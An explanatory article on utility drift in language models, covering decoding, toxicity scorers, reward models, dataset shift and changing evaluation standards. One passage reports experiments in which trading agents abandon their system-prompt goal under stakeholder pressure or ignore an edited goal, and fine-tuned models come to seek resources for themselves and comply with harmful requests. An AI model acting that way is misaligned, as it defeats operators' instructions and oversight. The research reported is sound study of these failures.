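# Utility drift in deployed language models: when the definition of a good output changes after training

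## How language models are trained, sampled and judged

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a given text. Other software uses those probabilities to generate a continuation. Chat assistants, translation systems and coding tools run on such models. Developers build a model with one definition of a good output in mind, but the people who later use it may judge it by another. This difference is called utility drift. In the usual example, a model has learned to predict text from the web, and a company then needs it to produce text free of abuse.

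### Tokens, likelihood and perplexity

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are whole words, but words in other languages are split more often. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The model is a large neural network that takes the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. In the textbook's example, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". These probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training.

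The probability of a whole text, given its input, is its likelihood. One obtains it by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens, each taken in the context of those before it. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "The dog barked." the probabilities 0.1 for "The", 0.05 for "dog", 0.4 for "barked" and 0.8 for the full stop. The likelihood of the sentence is then

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.0016.

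Each additional token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one, so even ordinary long texts have tiny likelihoods. Perplexity corrects for length by taking the nth root of 1/likelihood, where n is the number of tokens. Here 1/0.0016 is 625, and the fourth root of 625 is 5, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, but Jurafsky and Martin warn that the comparison is only safe between models that split text into tokens in the same way.

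Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which at each position in a document is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For the four tokens above, the losses are 2.30, 3.00, 0.92 and 0.22 (natural logarithms). Their average is 1.61, and raising e to that power gives the same perplexity as before, 5. Gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so if that token belongs to a false statement or an insult, the adjustment makes that statement or insult more probable.

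### From probabilities to an output

Decoding is the procedure that turns a language model's token probabilities into text. The simplest kind is greedy search, which takes the most probable token at every step. This does not always produce the most probable text, because the most probable token at one step can lead to improbable tokens later. The online textbook chapter *Beam Search* demonstrates this with a worked example.

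*Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical model that is asked for the shortest first name of any US president. The model's training ended before Joe Biden took office. The numbers below are invented but follow the structure of the paper's example. Each name has two tokens, and the remaining probability at the second step goes to other endings.

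| Answer | First token | Second token | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| James | "Ja", 0.5 | "mes", 0.6 | 0.30 |
| John | "Joh", 0.4 | "n", 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Joe | "Jo", 0.1 | "e", 0.2 | 0.02 |

Greedy search takes "Ja" and ends with "James", although "John" is more likely. Beam search can avoid this mistake by keeping several partial outputs, called beams, at once. At each step, it extends every beam with its most likely next tokens, then keeps only the best few results. With two beams, it keeps both "Ja" and "Joh", compares the probabilities of "James" (0.30) and "John" (0.36), and returns "John". With more steps and branches, beam search can still miss the most likely text if it discards the beginning of that text early.

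Both methods return the same output every time. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability, so "Joe" would appear about once in fifty attempts. Jurafsky and Martin describe sampling as the most common method for large models, since greedy decoding tends to produce generic, repetitive text. However, plain sampling regularly picks odd tokens, because each rare token is improbable but there are so many of them.

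Practitioners therefore trim the distribution. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, the draw in the table would be between "Ja" and "Joh", excluding "Joe". The software can also divide the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. In the "So long and thanks for" example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A temperature above one flattens the distribution, but no temperature changes the order of the tokens.

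### Utility

Once Biden had become president, the right answer to the question was "Joe". Neither greedy search nor beam search finds it, because both look for the model's most probable output, which is "John". Adding more beams only makes the search more certain to return "John".

A utility function makes the intended target explicit by assigning a score u(y|x) for how good an output y is as a response to an input x. The ideal output is the y with the highest u(y|x), whereas likelihood-based decoding aims for the y with the highest probability under the model, p(y|x). In the example, u is 1 for "Joe" and 0 for the other names, so the ideal output is "Joe", but likelihood-based decoding aims for "John" because the model gives it the highest probability.

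Developers aim for likelihood as a substitute for utility because, according to Josifoski and colleagues, most utility functions of practical interest are hard to optimise directly. Likelihood can be a good substitute. When the researchers tested a model that extracts facts from sentences on data of the same kind as its training data, its most likely outputs were usually exactly right.

The definition of utility depends on the task. For translation, it is how well the output conveys the message of the original. Researchers commonly approximate this with BLEU, which scores how closely the word sequences in a translation match those in a reference translation, so a good translation that uses different words can score badly. For question answering, utility is whether the answer is correct, which can also be checked against a reference.

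Toxicity has no such reference, so researchers train a classifier, a model that takes a text and returns a number. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective API, a commercial tool trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. It defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Its developers calibrated the score, which lies between 0 and 1, as a probability, so about seven in ten comments that score 0.7 should be toxic. The score measures how likely a comment is to be toxic, not how severe it is, so an obvious but mild insult may score higher than a veiled threat. Gehman and colleagues counted a prompt as toxic when its score exceeded 0.5. For a task that demands non-toxic text, one minus the score can serve as the utility.

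Three of the researchers judged 100 web documents by hand and agreed with the toxicity classifier on 88% of them. On 100 texts from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, agreement fell to 80%. The samples are small and the classifier is the 2020 version, but anyone who uses a classifier to choose among a model's outputs depends on its accuracy on model-written text. Gehman and colleagues also review earlier studies, which found that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions a minority identity ("I'm a gay man") and in African American English. A toxicity classifier is a scorer, a separate program that estimates utility, and its estimate can differ from the judgment of the people it stands in for.

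### Pretraining, post-training and reward models

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers minimise the cross-entropy loss on text that comes mostly from the web. Meta pretrained its open model Llama 3.1 405B on more than 15 trillion tokens. Developers filter the text beforehand, partly with toxicity classifiers. Jurafsky and Martin report that models trained on filtered text are somewhat less toxic but also worse at recognising toxicity.

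This stage produces a base model, which continues text and treats an instruction as more text to continue. When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, an early GPT model produced "The small dog crossed the road." This is a reasonable guess about what might follow on a web page, but it is useless as a translation. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model also reproduces whatever patterns its training text contained, including misinformation and abuse.

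Post-training is further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. Instruction tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss but applies it to suitable responses to instructions. In preference alignment, a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The last stage rewards the model for correct answers that software can verify, such as those to mathematical problems.

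Preference alignment often relies on a reward model, a scorer that developers train on such comparisons. An earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), sets out the method. The reward model gives each response a number r, and the probability that people prefer response a to response b is taken to be

1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))).

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Developers usually start from an existing language model and replace its final layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number.

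A reward model of this kind learns which of two responses people chose, and both may have been bad. One published preference dataset includes a question about whether ketchup is a smoothie. People rejected a plain "Yes" in favor of an answer that falsely claimed Americans call all bottled foods smoothies.

Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, but they hold it back. With reward as the only aim, the model would typically lose much of what it had learned in pretraining. The quantity they maximise is therefore the average reward minus a penalty, β × KL. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those it started with, and β sets the price of moving. Because of this penalty, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes post-training as redistributing probability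 within the pretrained distribution. Its experiments use a deliberately simplified setting, so the description may fit some commercial models better than others. It does suggest that outputs with almost no probability in the base model are hard to bring out by this route. (Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, dispenses with the separate reward model but keeps the restraint.)

### What an assistant's probabilities mean

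Nearly everyone who uses a language model today uses one that has gone through post-training, which affects how to interpret its probabilities. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base versions of two open models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with versions trained further on human preferences. The preference-trained versions had consistently higher perplexity on nine collections of text. This was true even for collections of chat and instruction data, and additional training on the test domains did not close the gap. When generating text, the preference-trained models also gave their top token a much higher probability, averaging nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models.

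Evidence from newer models points the same way, though it concerns human choices rather than web text. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on bargaining and other multi-round games. It compared the probabilities the models gave to options such as "accept" and "reject" with about 10,000 decisions by real players. The base model was closer in 213 comparisons and the post-trained one in 22. In single-round games, the post-trained models were ahead by about four to one. The researchers think post-training pulls a model's predictions toward what people approve of, which describes simple one-off decisions fairly well but long dealings with bluffing and retaliation badly. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) also found base models closer to human behaviour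 in almost every direct comparison, by a margin that grew over successive generations of the Qwen models.

A deployed assistant's probabilities reflect web text, example answers to instructions, and preferences that people recorded before release. The web-text model that must avoid toxicity is a simpler case than most real ones, but both present the same kind of difficulty because the weights reflect the standard that applied when training stopped.

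The standard for a good output can change after training, for example when a company rewrites its rules on medical advice or its customers begin to object to answers they used to like. The model's weights stay the same. The company can train the model further, or it can leave the model frozen, with its weights unchanged, and alter the prompt, the decoding or the checks on outputs. The company has to decide which of these will be enough.

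## What utility drift is and how it differs from other changes

The standard for a good output is only one of the things that can change after a model is deployed, and researchers call several of the other changes drift too. Josifoski and colleagues introduced "utility drift" as one of three reasons why the likelihood a model assigns to its outputs can differ from their utility.

### Three sources of misalignment

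Training imperfection arises because the dataset is finite, the loss is only a stand-in for what developers want, and gradient descent finds approximate solutions. Distribution shift occurs when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. Utility drift occurs when "the utility used in development differs from the utility at test time". The paper also describes it as a change in the model's intended use and, more narrowly, as a situation in which "the labels for the same data points are changing". All three descriptions fit the toxicity example, but only some of them fit harder ones.

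The researchers chose five tasks to cover the three sources.

| Task | Model | Measure of utility | Expected sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from sentences | GenIE | Match with the correct set of facts | Training imperfection |
| Translating English into French | mBART50 | BLEU | Training imperfection, distribution shift |
| Writing non-toxic text | GPT-2 | Toxicity classifier | All three |
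| Designing proteins that do not dissolve | ProtoGPT2 | Solubility classifier | All three |
| Judging whether sentences about sports are plausible | MT-NLG | Share of correct answers | All three |

The fact-extraction model trains and runs on the same kind of data, so its only problem is imperfect training. The translation model learned partly from texts in other domains, which adds distribution shift. GPT-2 learned to produce probable sequences of words, and ProtGPT2 learned to do the same with amino acids, but both then had to produce sequences with a particular property. The researchers consider utility drift the main problem in both cases.

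These assignments are expectations and were not measured. All three tasks with drift also have distribution shift. Likelihood was a poor guide to utility on the toxicity and protein tasks, but the experiments cannot separate the effect of drift from the effects of the other two sources.

Drift also needs to be distinguished from training imperfection. The paper's definition of training imperfection begins with a model "trained on a different objective than the true utility", which would cover drift as well. But better training of the same kind cannot remove the effects of drift. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, GPT-2 would predict web text exactly, and so would produce insults as often as web text contains them.

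The taxonomy seems to have drawn little discussion since. *Making the Most of your Model*, a doctoral thesis (Yoshida, 2023), restates it without objection, but the surrounding argument points to a gap. Yoshida imagines a model that predicts the next frame of a television programme from a faulty feed, in which one frame in 1,000 comes out black. If 2,000 real frames are equally likely to come next, they share a probability of 0.999, or about 0.0005 each, while the black frame has 0.001. A search for the most likely frame therefore returns the black one, even if the model is perfect.

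Yoshida suspects that the same thing happens with text. In a translation experiment by Stahlberg and Byrne, the most likely output was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. They blamed the model, but a little noise in the training data could have the same effect. If noise is the cause, the failure involves no distribution shift and no new standard, since nobody ever wanted empty translations. It fits the category of training imperfection only loosely, because more training on the same noisy data would not help. A bad output with a high likelihood is therefore not enough to show drift.

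### Drift as two utilities

The definition becomes precise with two utility functions over the same inputs and outputs. Let u0(y|x) be the utility under the standard used in development, and u1(y|x) the utility under the standard that applies in use. Utility drift is present when u0 and u1 differ for at least some pairs of input and output. Suppose an assistant has three possible answers to a question about a medicine, and the company has just tightened its rules:

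| Answer | u0 | u1 |
|---|---|---|
| States an exact dose | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gives the usual range and suggests asking a pharmacist | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Names no dose and refers the user to a doctor | 0.4 | 0.9 |

A system that chooses by u0 states the exact dose, which now scores 0.1. The best answer available scores 0.9, so the company loses 0.8. In general, the loss on an input x is

max u1(y|x) − u1(y0|x),

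where the maximum runs over all outputs y, and y0 is the output with the highest u0. The middle answer, which was second best under the old rules, would have lost only 0.1.

The amount of drift limits the loss but does not determine it. If a new standard halves every score, the order of the scores stays the same, so choosing by u0 causes no loss. (The change could still matter to a system with a fixed cut-off, such as one that withholds answers scoring below 0.5.) If no score moves by more than ε, the loss is at most 2ε, because the output that u0 ranks highest can fall by at most ε and any other output can rise by at most ε.

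An average score can hide a serious loss. If one question in twenty is about medicines and the new rules affect only those, a loss of 0.8 on those questions lowers the overall average by 0.04. An operator who watches only the overall score may not notice it.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Statisticians had names for changes between training and use well before language models became common. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines these changes for classifiers, which assign a label y to an input x. P(x) is the probability of each input, P(y) is the probability of each label, and P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input.

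In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then applied to cartoons. The inputs look different, but a cartoon cat is still labeled a cat. In label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, stays the same. For example, when a disease becomes more common, its symptoms do not change, but a doctor should suspect it more readily.

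Neither change affects what counts as a good output. If a translation model handles news well but contracts badly, the problem is covariate shift, because its users want a faithful translation in both cases.

Concept drift is a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays the same. For tasks such as diagnosis, where the class causes the features, Moreno-Torres and colleagues define it as a change in P(x|y) while P(y) stays the same. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey, applies the term more broadly, to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which would include covariate and label shift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) recommends definitions that let a single case include drift in both the classes and the covariates. Allowing both seems sensible for language models too, since a company may change its rules in the same month that it attracts a new kind of customer.

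On the narrower definition, concept drift comes closest to utility drift, and for a classifier the two can be the same event. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, gives an example from consumer credit. Lenders commonly count customers as defaulting once they are three months behind with repayments, but four months might be a more useful limit if economic conditions changed. The correct label for a customer who is three and a half months behind would then change from "default" to "no default". This is a change in P(y|x), and therefore concept drift. If the classifier's utility is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, the utility of answering "default" for that customer would also fall from 1 to 0, which is utility drift.

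In medical imaging, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, use the similar term "annotation shift" for cases where class definitions or annotation policies differ between development and use. In their example, a team of radiologists outlines brain tumours by hand, and a model trained on those outlines learns to reproduce the team's way of drawing them, which may not match the true anatomy. The same outline could count as wrong at a hospital where radiologists draw wider margins.

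Concept drift can also occur when the definition stays the same. In a recession, applicants with the same income and payment history may default more often, although "default" still means three months behind. P(y|x) has changed because people's circumstances have changed. The cause may make no difference to the learner. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) makes this point about criterion drift, its term for drift that stems from the learning algorithm's own choices but affects learning in the same way as concept drift in the data.

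Utility drift can occur without concept drift when the training data are things that people wrote. Yoshida considers the task of replying to comments on Reddit. Any reply that a user might post is acceptable if the aim is to simulate Reddit users, but jokes and insults are unacceptable if the aim is to be helpful. The probability that a user will post a given reply, P(y|x), is the same for both aims, and nobody has relabelled any data. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so a change in what their operators want need not appear in the data.

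*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of dataset shift for any learning system, because the change originates outside the learning procedure. Moreno-Torres and colleagues agree about the difficulty, and considered simultaneous changes in P(x) and P(y|x) impossible to solve at the time. Those judgments fit cases where the change comes without notice, such as when fraudsters change their methods or customers' tastes change. A company that rewrites its own policy is in a better position, since it knows when the standard changed and has the new one in writing.

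### When the model changes and the standard does not

The word "drift" also describes models that get worse by an unchanged standard. Goal drift, for instance, is the tendency of an agent (a model that acts through software tools) to depart from the goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Technical Report* by putting agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They used the system prompt, a standing instruction from the operator, to tell each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news items and emails from stakeholders that argued for the opposite goal but did not order it to adopt that goal.

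The drift score was the share of its budget that an agent put into suitable stocks without this pressure, minus the share it put into them under pressure. An agent whose share fell from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. With a plainly worded instruction to maximise profits, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored between 0.51 and 0.93. With an instruction to minimise emissions, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. The text that accumulated in the agents' context during a run changed their behaviour, while their weights and goal stayed the same.

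*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, and all of them kept almost perfectly to the profit goal for 30 steps. However, several drifted when they took over from an older model that had already drifted. In another test, an agent pursued profits for 15 steps, then the researchers edited the system prompt to demand low emissions and let the agent continue for 10 more. This test is much closer to utility drift, because a trade that was good under the old prompt could be bad under the new one.

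The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept the old goal. The researchers could not tell whether these models had missed the edit or had given more weight to their own earlier actions. Either way, their behaviour stayed the same after the standard changed, which is the reverse of goal drift.

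Behaviour can also change because the model's weights change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) studies how a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests, change after further training or an update. Kaplan trained versions of two small open models on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful, and asked each version the same questions. Training on harmful advice made the models seek more resources for themselves and comply with more harmful requests. In one model, which reasons before answering, the change hardly appeared until 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model changed steadily as the harmful share rose.

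This method depends on a fixed standard. Another model judges the answers, and Kaplan argues that the judge's biases cancel out as long as they are the same before and after training. If the standard changes between the two measurements, the difference in scores reflects changes in both the model and the judging.

Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal discuss a more speculative possibility, the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that a well-behaved AI system will tend to become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers keep selecting for good behaviour with the same imperfect tests. They think the hypothesis is probably false of current agents. It too concerns a changing system and fixed tests.

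An operator who has kept old inputs and outputs can often tell these changes apart. Rescoring the old outputs under the new standard isolates utility drift, because only the standard has changed. To find out whether the model has changed, the operator can run the old inputs through it again and score the results under the old standard. Comparing old inputs with recent ones should reveal covariate shift. Hand warns, however, that organisations often fail to keep the raw data needed to apply a new definition to old cases. For example, a lender that stored only the word "default" cannot work out which customers were more than four months behind.

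### Four hard cases

The label for the question about the shortest first name of a US president changed from "John" to "Joe", but this is not utility drift, because a good output was still a correct answer. Josifoski and colleagues use the example to illustrate misalignment in general and do not assign it to any of their three sources of misalignment.

Whether this counts as drift depends on what the input x includes. If x is only the wording of the question, then u("Joe"|x) rose from 0 to 1 and utility drifted. If x also includes the date, a single utility function gives "John" for 2019 and "Joe" for 2022, and only the input has changed. The second reading is more useful because it separates two problems with different remedies. A model with outdated facts needs newer information, such as a current list of presidents, whereas a model held to a new standard needs to produce different answers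 even though the facts are the same. Adding a date to the question is a quick way to distinguish the two problems. Someone who asks for the shortest name as of 2019 should still get "John", while a company's new rules on medical advice apply whatever date the question specifies.

In the sports task, MT-NLG judges whether a sentence such as "Jack Eichel dunked the ball" is plausible (Eichel is an ice hockey player). The standard for these judgments did not replace an earlier one, because nobody had judged the model's answers about sport by a different rule before. The researchers nevertheless expect drift to be the main problem, because nobody had trained MT-NLG for this task.

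The task fits the definition only if predicting text counts as the old objective. One of the model's replies, "hmm? well, i'm not really sure", was quite a good continuation by that measure, since people write such things online, but it was useless as a verdict on the sentence. Rejecting this reading as too generous would mean rejecting the toxicity example as well, since GPT-2 had no earlier rule about toxicity, only the aim of predicting text. It seems better to accept both and recognise that drift can arise either when someone puts a model to a new use or when someone revises the standard for an existing use.

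A drawback of this reading is that almost any use of a base model involves drift. The notion is narrower for assistants because their developers have already trained them to answer many kinds of questions, so asking one about sport is an ordinary use.

Suppose a hospital and the maker of a children's game start using the same assistant on the same day. The hospital wants exact doses, and the game maker wants no medical advice at all. Their utilities differ, so at most one can equal u0, and at least one customer therefore faces utility drift. This counts as drift even though nothing has changed over time, because the definition compares development with use. If both customers use the same weights, further training toward the hospital's standard may well make the assistant worse for the game maker.

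If, however, the developers trained the assistant to follow whatever rules a customer puts in the system prompt, those rules are part of the input, and the old objective already covers both customers. In that case, drift begins only when a customer wants something the developers did not allow for.

The last case is a change in how bad each kind of error is. A forum's software estimates that a comment has a 20% chance of being toxic. If publishing a toxic comment and blocking a harmless one each count as a loss of 1, publishing has an expected loss of 0.2 and blocking 0.8, so the forum publishes. After a scandal, the forum decides that publishing a toxic comment counts as a loss of 10. Publishing now has an expected loss of 2, compared with 0.8 for blocking, so the forum blocks the comment.

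This case is drift under one of the paper's two wordings but not the other. No label has changed, since a toxic comment is still toxic, and Hand likewise treats a change in costs as quite distinct from a change in class definitions. But the same decision about the same comment now has a different utility, so this is drift under the two-utility definition, though a mild form. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) separates learning the facts from choosing how to classify in light of them. Here the estimate of 20% is as good as before, and only the choice of how to classify has to change.

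The two-utility definition is therefore enough to classify the cases of the two customers and the changed costs, as long as it is clear what the input includes. The president question and the sports task each require a further decision. The president question is a case of outdated knowledge if the state of the world counts as part of the input, and the sports task is a case of utility drift if predicting text counts as an earlier standard.

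## How standards for good output change in practice

Sometimes a company announces a new standard in a dated document, such as a revised content policy. More often, standards change without an announcement, as when a vendor retrains the tool that scores outputs, the people who judge outputs revise their views, or a customer expects more of a model than its developers tested for. Researchers have studied such changes by having the same items judged twice, but they often have difficulty telling whether a different judgment reflects a new standard or an inconsistent judge.

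### A company rewrites its rules

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company measures the effect of a new content policy. Pinterest keeps a "golden set" of posts that trained specialists have labelled, for instance as adult content or not. When the policy changes, the specialists label the same posts again under the new wording, and the company draws a diagram of the flow from old labels to new. Policy and product teams can study this change, called the "policy delta", before anyone updates the instructions for human reviewers or the prompts for the language models that enforce the policy.

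Relabeling the same posts under a new policy measures utility drift almost directly. If a correct verdict has a utility of 1 and a wrong one a utility of 0, the old and new utilities differ on exactly the posts whose labels changed. Distribution shift cannot explain the difference, because the posts are the same. However, the paper's text does not report how many labels changed. Some would probably have changed even under the old policy, because specialists are not perfectly consistent, and the procedure does not include relabeling under the old policy to estimate how many.

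Pinterest then scores its human reviewers and language models against the new labels alone. Tian and colleagues consider this enough to detect a system that has become worse at applying the unchanged rules, because its overall score would fall. But a model that corrects ten verdicts under the new rule and makes ten new errors under the unchanged rules keeps the same score. Since both sets of labels exist, Pinterest could easily report separate scores for the posts whose labels changed and for the rest.

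### A vendor retrains the scorer

An operator's standard for good output can change without any change in its policy if another company supplies the scores. This happened with Perspective API, the toxicity classifier used to score *RealToxicityPrompts*. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) rescored the dataset's roughly 99,000 prompts in February 2023 and compared the results with the scores published in 2020. The number of prompts classed as toxic, with scores above 0.5, fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic. The researchers saw no formal notice to users that the classifier had changed.

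The researchers then examined HELM, a public benchmark that compared 37 language models. In its toxicity test, each model continues the same prompts, and the main result is the fraction of continuations that Perspective API scores as toxic. HELM scored each model around the time it was added and kept that score, so the ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective API. When the researchers rescored the stored continuations in April 2023, the fraction changed for 13 models, which produced 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd as its toxic fraction fell from 0.107 to 0.090. A model from Anthropic dropped five places, although its fraction rose only from 0.093 to 0.095.

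Many models scored within a few thousandths of each other, so the changes in ranking exaggerate how much the scores moved. The least toxic models, mostly from Cohere, where the researchers worked, stayed near the top. Even so, these changes appeared when HELM had been running for only about six months.

Whether this counts as utility drift depends on what the operator wants. If a forum's rule is to publish nothing that scores above 0.5, the score is the utility, and the standard changed when the vendor updated the classifier. If the forum wants to avoid text that its readers find abusive, the readers may have the same standard as before, and only the classifier's error has changed. The new scores may well be better, since the vendor retrains the classifier partly to correct its biases. To find out, the forum would need new judgments from its readers, because rescoring the prompts only compares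 one version of the classifier with another.

Perspective will stay active until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs it, will not help users move to another tool. A score of 0.5 on a new tool will not mean what it meant on Perspective. Until the service closes, an operator can run a fixed set of texts through both tools and compare the results to choose a new cut-off. After that, operators will be able to compare the tools only on texts with stored Perspective scores.

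### People revise their criteria as they judge

People who judge outputs often have no written policy to start from. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners develop criteria for judging the outputs of a model that extracts names and other entities from tweets. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, which the participants edited. They then graded outputs as good or bad while the tool searched for automatic checks that agreed with their grades.

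Grading outputs changed participants' criteria, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two of the latter group initially marked down any output in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Under that looser rule, an output with four proper nouns and one common noun would be good instead of bad. One of the two also mentioned giving bad grades to outputs that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

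These participants may have wanted "most" all along and written the rule badly. In that case, only their description of their utility changed. Shankar and colleagues think more time would not solve the problem, because the criteria depend on which outputs people happen to see. They compare this to teachers who adjust a marking scheme as they read students' work. A short study of nine people on a task the researchers chose cannot show whether criteria eventually settle. Either way, the operator's immediate problem is that a checker built from the first few grades enforces a rule its author has already dropped.

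Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, found the same effect in nutrition and mathematics teaching. They had experts, ordinary users and five language models write criteria after reading only the prompt, and again after reading a model's output. The criteria changed between the stages and became more alike across the three groups, because all three drew on features of the output. This is a reason for caution about criteria that people write after seeing outputs, which catch faults that nobody foresaw but may neglect whatever the output leaves out.

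### Opinions that change and opinions that wobble

Ratings can differ from one month to the next even if nobody has deliberately changed the criteria. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six ideas from an AI system and one human-written idea taken from a recent paper in the rater's field. The human-written idea was the same in both rounds, though the raters did not know it would return. Between rounds, Zhang, Wang and Chen used the first ratings to adjust how the system selected its ideas.

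The AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second round, after the adjustment, but the human-written idea, which nobody had improved, scored 0.44 points higher. Relative to the human-written idea, the AI ideas fell by about 0.15 points, so their higher scores may only mean that the raters had become more generous.

These numbers don't fully support the paper's title. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in the human-written idea's score runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. The interval for the corrected gain runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real improvement of nearly half a point is possible. The evidence that individual raters were inconsistent is much stronger. Agreement between a person's two ratings of the same idea was 0.59, on a measure where 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's rating would have to move by about 4.4 points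 out of 10 before anyone could be confident that the person's opinion had changed.

Moral judgments are similarly unstable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as number of dependents and years of life gained. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these six between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

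The changes were more common when each patient had several advantages over the other. Noise could easily produce this pattern, since someone who is nearly indifferent between two patients may choose either one, but the researchers take it as evidence that the instability is more than random noise. The statistical models they fitted to each person's choices in each session are better evidence of real change. Agreement between these models fell as the time between sessions increased, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

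Some participants also came to rely more heavily on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have settled on this view after thinking it through, or they may have been tired and taken a shortcut. An AI system meant to follow their values should adopt the new pattern in the first case and probably ignore it in the second, but the choices look the same in both. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

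### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

A standard can also change when a model moves from development into real work. Coding benchmarks usually check a model's solution with automated tests, and developers can use such tests as a reward in training. A software project's maintainers require more than passing tests before they accept ("merge") a proposed change, called a pull request (PR).

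METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards on the same code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three open-source projects in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models and 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They accepted 68% of the human-written changes.

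METR used that 68% to correct for inconsistent reviewing. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its corrected score is 34/68, or 50%. After this correction, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Only part of this gap comes from a difference in standards. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests never measured, but they rejected others because the code did not fix the problem or broke something else. Developers who relied on the tests also wanted working code, so in those cases the tests were a poor measure of the old objective. Unlike human contributors, the models could not revise their work after feedback. The models all date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. METR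 adds that maintainers' own standards may shift as AI agents write and review more code.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so a correct solution that works differently can fail them. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one of those issues.

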